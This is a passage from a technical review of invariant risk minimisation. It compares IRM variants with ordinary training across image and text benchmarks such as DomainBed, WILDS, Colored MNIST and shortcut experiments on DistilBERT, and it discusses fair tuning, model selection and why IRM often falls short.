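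Their theorem states that the causal subgraph has the smallest shift between environments, but they also assume that changes of environment mostly affect the rest of the graph. This assumption is stronger than IRM's and sometimes false. In Colored MNIST, red and green are about equally common in every environment, so a method that prefers features with a stable distribution could keep the colour. Such a method can also reject a cause whose own distribution changes, as in the earlier two-input example.

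### What happens in a new regime

These methods differ in what has to remain true when conditions change after training.

| Method | Source of environments | What the method tries to keep stable | What a new regime must leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 for smart cities | Monitoring stations | Best multiplier for each output | Relation between invariant features and pollution |
| FOIL | Periods inferred from the series | Surrogate loss across periods | Relation between invariant features and the shape of the outcome |
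| diffIRM | Altered copies of the data | Optimality of one predictor across copies | Effect of the features that the mask protects |
| CaST | Causal model | Effect of causes after adjustment | Causal relations in the model |
| EERM | Altered graphs | Loss across altered graphs | Relation between invariant features and the label |
| DIAN | None | Forecast when variant patterns change places | Usefulness of the patterns learned in training |
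| IDG | None | Distribution of the selected subgraph | Link between that subgraph and the label |

In the railway example from the previous section, suppose that training ends before the station opens, so X₂ has had no effect on the label. FOIL can't find a period in which X₂ affects the label, because none exists in its data. DiffIRM can't produce an example of this effect either, because it alters the inputs but keeps the original labels. Both would ignore X₂ after the opening, as ERM would.

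Smaller changes can cause the same problem. Wu, Teng and colleagues point out that the delay between a cause and its effect may shift as conditions change. If people respond to rising case numbers after one week in one period and after two weeks in another, neither week's case count has a stable coefficient, although cases affect visits in both periods. An invariance method that treats each week's count as a separate feature would tend to discard both. To keep them, the model would need an input that indicates the current delay, or recent labelled data to estimate it from.

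## Does IRM beat ordinary training in fair comparisons?

Many of IRM's published gains come from experiments in which the researchers knew which feature was spurious, and some of them also tuned IRM on the test data. On standard image benchmarks, IRM has usually done no better than a well-tuned ERM model. IRM still outperforms ERM by wide margins when researchers build environments that expose a particular shortcut.

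### What a fair comparison requires

Each method should get the same number of tuning attempts. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies between settings following a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 16 random settings will then beat a single random setting by about 3.5 points on average. A researcher who tries 16 settings for a new method and one for ERM would therefore find a false advantage for the new method.

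Deciding how to choose among the settings is harder. Some researchers pick the one with the best accuracy in the test environment, which is called oracle selection. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* that this often gives over-optimistic results.

Validation data from the training environments avoid this problem but favour models that rely on spurious features. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour classifies 85% of these images correctly, while a perfect digit classifier gets only 75% right, so a user would choose a penalty weight of zero. Holding out a whole environment does not help when there are only two, because IRM trained on the remaining one is just ERM.

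Another option is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by the label and a suspected spurious feature. The colour rule scores 0% on images whose colour disagrees with the label, so selecting models by this measure would rule it out. But the user has to know which feature to suspect. The measure can also mislead if it is computed on data that resemble the training data. When Tan and colleagues trained ERM with five random seeds, worst-group accuracy before the shift did not predict worst-group accuracy after it.

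A fair comparison should also give ERM the same information as IRM, including the source of each example. With that information, researchers can balance the sources and labels before ordinary training, which is sometimes enough to beat IRM.

### Benchmarks with natural shifts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, introduced the best-known fair comparison, DomainBed, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). DomainBed tests image classification methods on environments that were absent from training. It tries random combinations of settings for each algorithm and dataset and compares the best results, so ERM gets as much tuning as its rivals.

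The results were disappointing for IRM. Zhang and colleagues note that ERM could outperform IRMv1 on the image collections PACS and VLCS. Tan and colleagues find that gains over ERM are inconsistent and often marginal, both in DomainBed and in their own results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves cautioned that such negative findings apply only to the settings tested.

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), collects naturally occurring shifts between domains and subpopulations, including some in text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training on WILDS either.

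A 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov varied the environments for a single task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The genres apparently did not differ in the way that would have exposed the bias.

The results for shifts over time are mixed. With time periods as environments, IRM did worse than ERM in Choraria and colleagues' tests on house prices and scientific papers. It did better than ERM in Lin and colleagues' test on house prices and on the four datasets used to test FOIL. The two house-price studies used different training periods, and Lin and colleagues normalised prices within each year, which may have removed some of the concept shift.

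### Seven variants and 19 test environments

Zhang and colleagues compared seven versions of IRM on seven datasets: IRMv1, V-REx, IRM games, Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM, Fishr and IRMv0. Fishr penalises differences between environments in the variance of the loss gradients. IRMv0 trains a full predictor on top of the representation instead of fixing a single multiplier.

Part of the apparent difference between these methods came from the batch size. On Colored MNIST, their average accuracies ranged from 65.4% to 67.9% when each training step used all 50,000 images, and from 67.7% to 68.8% with batches of about 1,000. IRMv0 gained most, rising from 65.4% to 68.4%. Three more elaborate techniques for large batches also helped, but the best of them raised the average of the seven methods only from 67.0% to 67.6%, compared with 68.4% for small batches.

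The ranking also depended on the test environment. In the usual test, where colour disagrees with the label in 90% of cases, IRM games did better than Fishr, and Fishr better than IRMv1. Zhang and colleagues then used 19 test environments, with disagreement rates from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 points. With large batches, the order reversed. Average accuracy was 67.1% for IRMv1, 67.05% for Fishr and 65.5% for IRM games. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst environments was 3.4 points for IRMv1, 8.8 for IRM games and 90.7 for ERM.

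Testing in several environments gives a fuller picture, but the average accuracy still depends on which environments the researcher includes. A rule that predicts the label from colour alone is right in 95% of cases in the first environment and 5% in the last, and it averages 50% over all 19. ERM averaged 49.2%. In the six environments where colour disagrees with the label in at most 30% of cases, the colour rule would beat IRMv1's average of about 68%. A user who expects only small changes in the reliability of colour would therefore do better with ERM.

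Zhang and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, BLOC-IRM, which modifies IRM games. It keeps the averaged predictor w̄, but each wᵉ is now the best predictor for environment e, given the current representation. Training then solves

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) + λ·‖∇_w Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ)‖² ]

where the gradient is taken at w = w̄. The penalty is necessary because an average of the best predictors need not be best anywhere. In the two-input example, the best slope on X₂ differs between the two environments, so the average slope is wrong in both. To save computation, BLOC-IRM approximates each wᵉ by a single step of gradient descent. It then differentiates through that step to find out how changing Φ would change the average.

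The table gives average accuracies over several test environments, all with ResNet-18 and small batches.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Object | Colour | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit added to a photograph | 40.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| CelebA (smiling) | Hair colour | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | Surroundings | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
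| PACS | Texture | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

IRMv1 beat ERM by more than 20 points on the two artificial datasets and by almost nothing on CelebA, and it trailed ERM by up to a point on VLCS and PACS. BLOC-IRM had the highest average on all five datasets, but it led ERM by only 0.4 to 1.0 points on CelebA, VLCS, and PACS. Fishr was the only existing variant that beat ERM on PACS.

### Different shortcuts in text

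The most favourable recent evidence comes from a study by Grunenwald and colleagues published in November 2026. They examined whether IRM's success depends on how a spurious feature becomes associated with the label. Their models classified Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful, AG News articles by topic, and IMDB film descriptions as thriller or romance.

For each task, they created three kinds of shortcut:

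- Label-generated: they inserted words such as "sun" or "moon" throughout a text. The word matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted feature. The feature misrepresented the hidden variable in 1% and 10% of training cases, and always in the test.
- Selection bias: they chose texts so that a feature, such as length, agreed with the label in 70% and 90% of training cases, but never in the test.

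Both methods trained only a linear classifier on the fixed output of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of new texts that would have to contain the reversed shortcut for IRM to be more accurate overall, if the rest resembled the training data.

| Shortcut and task | Training-like data: ERM, IRM | Reversed shortcut: ERM, IRM | Share needed for IRM to win |
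|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4%, 75.8% | 11.7%, 67.2% | 9% |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0%, 76.9% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 10% |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2%, 79.0% | 14.7%, 72.8% | 4% |
| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9%, 83.3% | 50.1%, 63.8% | 21% |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2%, 74.5% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 20% |
| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0%, 71.8% | 62.2%, 69.1% | 24% |
| Selection bias, Amazon | 84.3%, 78.8% | 54.4%, 72.1% | 24% |
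| Selection bias, AG News | 92.6%, 88.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 36% |
| Selection bias, IMDB | 79.4%, 71.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% | 14% |

IRM beat ordinary training in all nine comparisons after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but did worse in all nine before it, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely a reversal is. IRM also began to rely less on the shortcut when the shortcut's reliability differed only slightly between the training environments, and it usually did better as the difference grew. The training sets contained about 70,000 to 100,000 texts, which makes small differences easier to detect.

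Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the reversed data, which is oracle selection. They tried four weights, from 50 to 125, at four levels of label noise. The selection method probably matters little for two of the three shortcuts, label-generated shortcuts and selection bias, because all four weights beat ERM in 23 of the 24 combinations of task, shortcut and noise level.

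The results for confounding are less secure. In the same search, ERM beat all four versions of IRM in all twelve combinations of task and noise level, although Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM consistently did better. On AG News with 20% label noise, for example, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM at most 78.3%. The search averages over two correlation strengths, so its settings may differ from the main comparison's, but IRM's advantage under confounding evidently isn't robust.

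Label noise also changed which method scored higher. With the label-generated shortcut on AG News, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% when the labels were clean. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM reached 80.5%. This fits the theoretical result described earlier that the IRM objective does little to discourage reliance on a spurious feature when invariant features already determine the label.

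Besides inserting neutral words as shortcuts, Grunenwald and colleagues tested a shortcut already present in the texts, gender. Bias in Bios contains 397,000 biographies labelled with profession and gender. They paired a profession typical of men with one typical of women, and resampled the texts so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. At test time they reversed the association. IRM improved accuracy for all ten pairs, raising the average from 43.4% to 78.8%.

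The gain was largest where the professions were hard to tell apart. Average accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five pairs with the most similar biographies, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five most different pairs. The hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, improved from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. These experiments used 25% label noise, so they don't show how much IRM would help with the original labels.

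A final test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The names matched the review's sentiment in 100% and 85% of training cases. The table compares ERM with IRM at a penalty weight of 100.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
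| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM relied much less on the names, but its pooled accuracy was 3.5 points lower. A weight of 10 gave a pooled accuracy of 74.5%, slightly above ERM, but left most of the reliance on names in place. A researcher who looked only at pooled accuracy would prefer the smaller weight and miss how badly that model handles misleading names.

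### When sources change their share of positive cases

Tan and colleagues studied provenance shift, which is common when people combine data from several places. Suppose one hospital deliberately collects notes about patients with drug problems and later switches to ordinary admissions. The share of positive cases at that hospital falls, but the abbreviations and style of its notes stay the same. A model that has learned to associate that style with drug abuse will then overestimate how common drug abuse is there.

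In their experiments, the two sources were the same size and the two labels were equally common. During training, about 20% of examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive. The main test swapped these shares. For every algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, picked the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and ran it with five random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the swap.

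| Task | ERM | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| Hospital mortality | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Average | 57% | 59% | 65% |

IRM's average was two points above ERM's, but the standard deviations for single tasks ranged from two to six points. Downsampling, which discards examples until every combination of source and label is equally common, was clearly better on average, although it keeps only 40% of the data in this design. Repeating the under-represented examples instead gave an average of 64%. The pattern was similar when Tan and colleagues replaced the source with sex, race or genre.

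IRM is poorly suited to this shift even in theory. For example, a phrase might indicate the correct label 75% of the time in both sources. When it points to a positive case, the probability of a positive label is 43% in the source with few positive cases and 92% in the other. If the sources are the environments, the full IRM constraint would therefore rule out using the phrase on its own.

A representation that combines the phrase and the source would also satisfy the constraint, however, because none of its values occurs in both environments. With cross-entropy, either representation satisfies IRMv1, which only tests whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, but the risk term then favours including the source. The best classifier that uses both follows the source, so it is right 80% of the time in training and 20% after the swap, compared with 75% in both for the phrase alone.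 Downsampling solves the problem by removing the association between source and label before training.

Grunenwald and colleagues also point out that when the label influences the text, a change in how common the labels are changes the best prediction for a given text, even if each label still produces the same kinds of text. They kept the label frequencies constant in their experiments, so IRM's success there does not extend to provenance shift.

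### Pretrained image networks

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, May 2026) included IRM as a baseline for a new method. The experiments used ResNet-50, a larger image network already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The datasets included Spawrious, a set of synthetic pictures of dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and test. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

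| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0% / 25.1% | 65.1% / 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% / 23.7% | 89.2% / 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0% / 84.1% | 93.0% / 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4% / 54.9% | 64.7% / 35.2% |

These results favor IRM on three of the four tasks, but ERM sampled training examples at random, while IRM sampled equally from each environment. Five other methods with balanced sampling reached worst-group accuracies of 84.7% to 86.0% on Waterbirds, so the sampling may account for most of IRM's lead there. The ERM result was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 21 points for worst-group accuracy. Training ERM with the same balanced sampling would show how much the IRM penalty adds.

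The hard version of Spawrious is more informative because IRM lost despite the balanced sampling. Three other invariance methods with the same sampling averaged about 77%, close to ERM. IRM's results varied little between runs, so a few failed runs can't explain its deficit of nearly 13 points. Medina and colleagues tuned their baselines with 20 random trials over DomainBed's ranges, so a single bad choice of settings is also an unlikely explanation.

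### Why IRM often falls short

Lopez-Paz judged in November 2026 that the evidence for IRM as a superior alternative to ERM "was limited". His first explanation is that labels carry little information. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and in Colored MNIST, where 25% of labels are wrong, it carries only about 0.19 bits about the digit group. Many rules can therefore fit the same labels. His second explanation is that the original IRM problem is non-convex and hard to compute, so researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1.

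The text experiments suggest that scarce information in the labels does not by itself stop IRM from working, because IRM removed several shortcuts using ordinary labels. Those experiments trained only 768 weights for the two-class tasks, so the model had little capacity to memorise its training set. Grunenwald and colleagues left open whether IRM would do as well if the whole language model were trainable.

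Poor optimisation explains part of the problem. Changing only the batch size raised the average of the seven variants by 1.4 points on Colored MNIST, but a model trained on greyscale images reached 73.4%, about five points above that improved average. Small batches did not give IRMv1 an advantage over ERM on PACS or VLCS.

Unsuitable environments cause a different failure, which better optimisation can't fix. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute IRM's weak results to environments that are too similar and networks that are too large. The contrast between natural genres and constructed environments in the study by Dranker and colleagues supports their point about similar environments.

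On a controlled task, researchers can tell these two causes apart by comparing how models score on IRM's training objective. If a known invariant model, such as one trained on greyscale images, scores better than the trained model, the optimiser has failed. If the model that relies on colour scores better, the optimiser has worked and the problem is in the objective or the environments.

Some benchmarks also test shifts that IRM was not designed for. If the full image determines the label, as it may in PACS, IRM's constraint does not favor shape over texture. Under provenance shift, by contrast, even the relation between a useful phrase and the label varies by source. A poor result on either kind of benchmark is a good reason not to use IRM for that kind of task, but it is weak evidence about how IRM performs on tasks with noisy labels and a shortcut whose reliability varies.

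Lopez-Paz now suggests looking for invariance in the answers of language models, whose written reasoning carries more information than a label. A model would answer the same question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and keep only what the answers have in common. He has not tested the idea.
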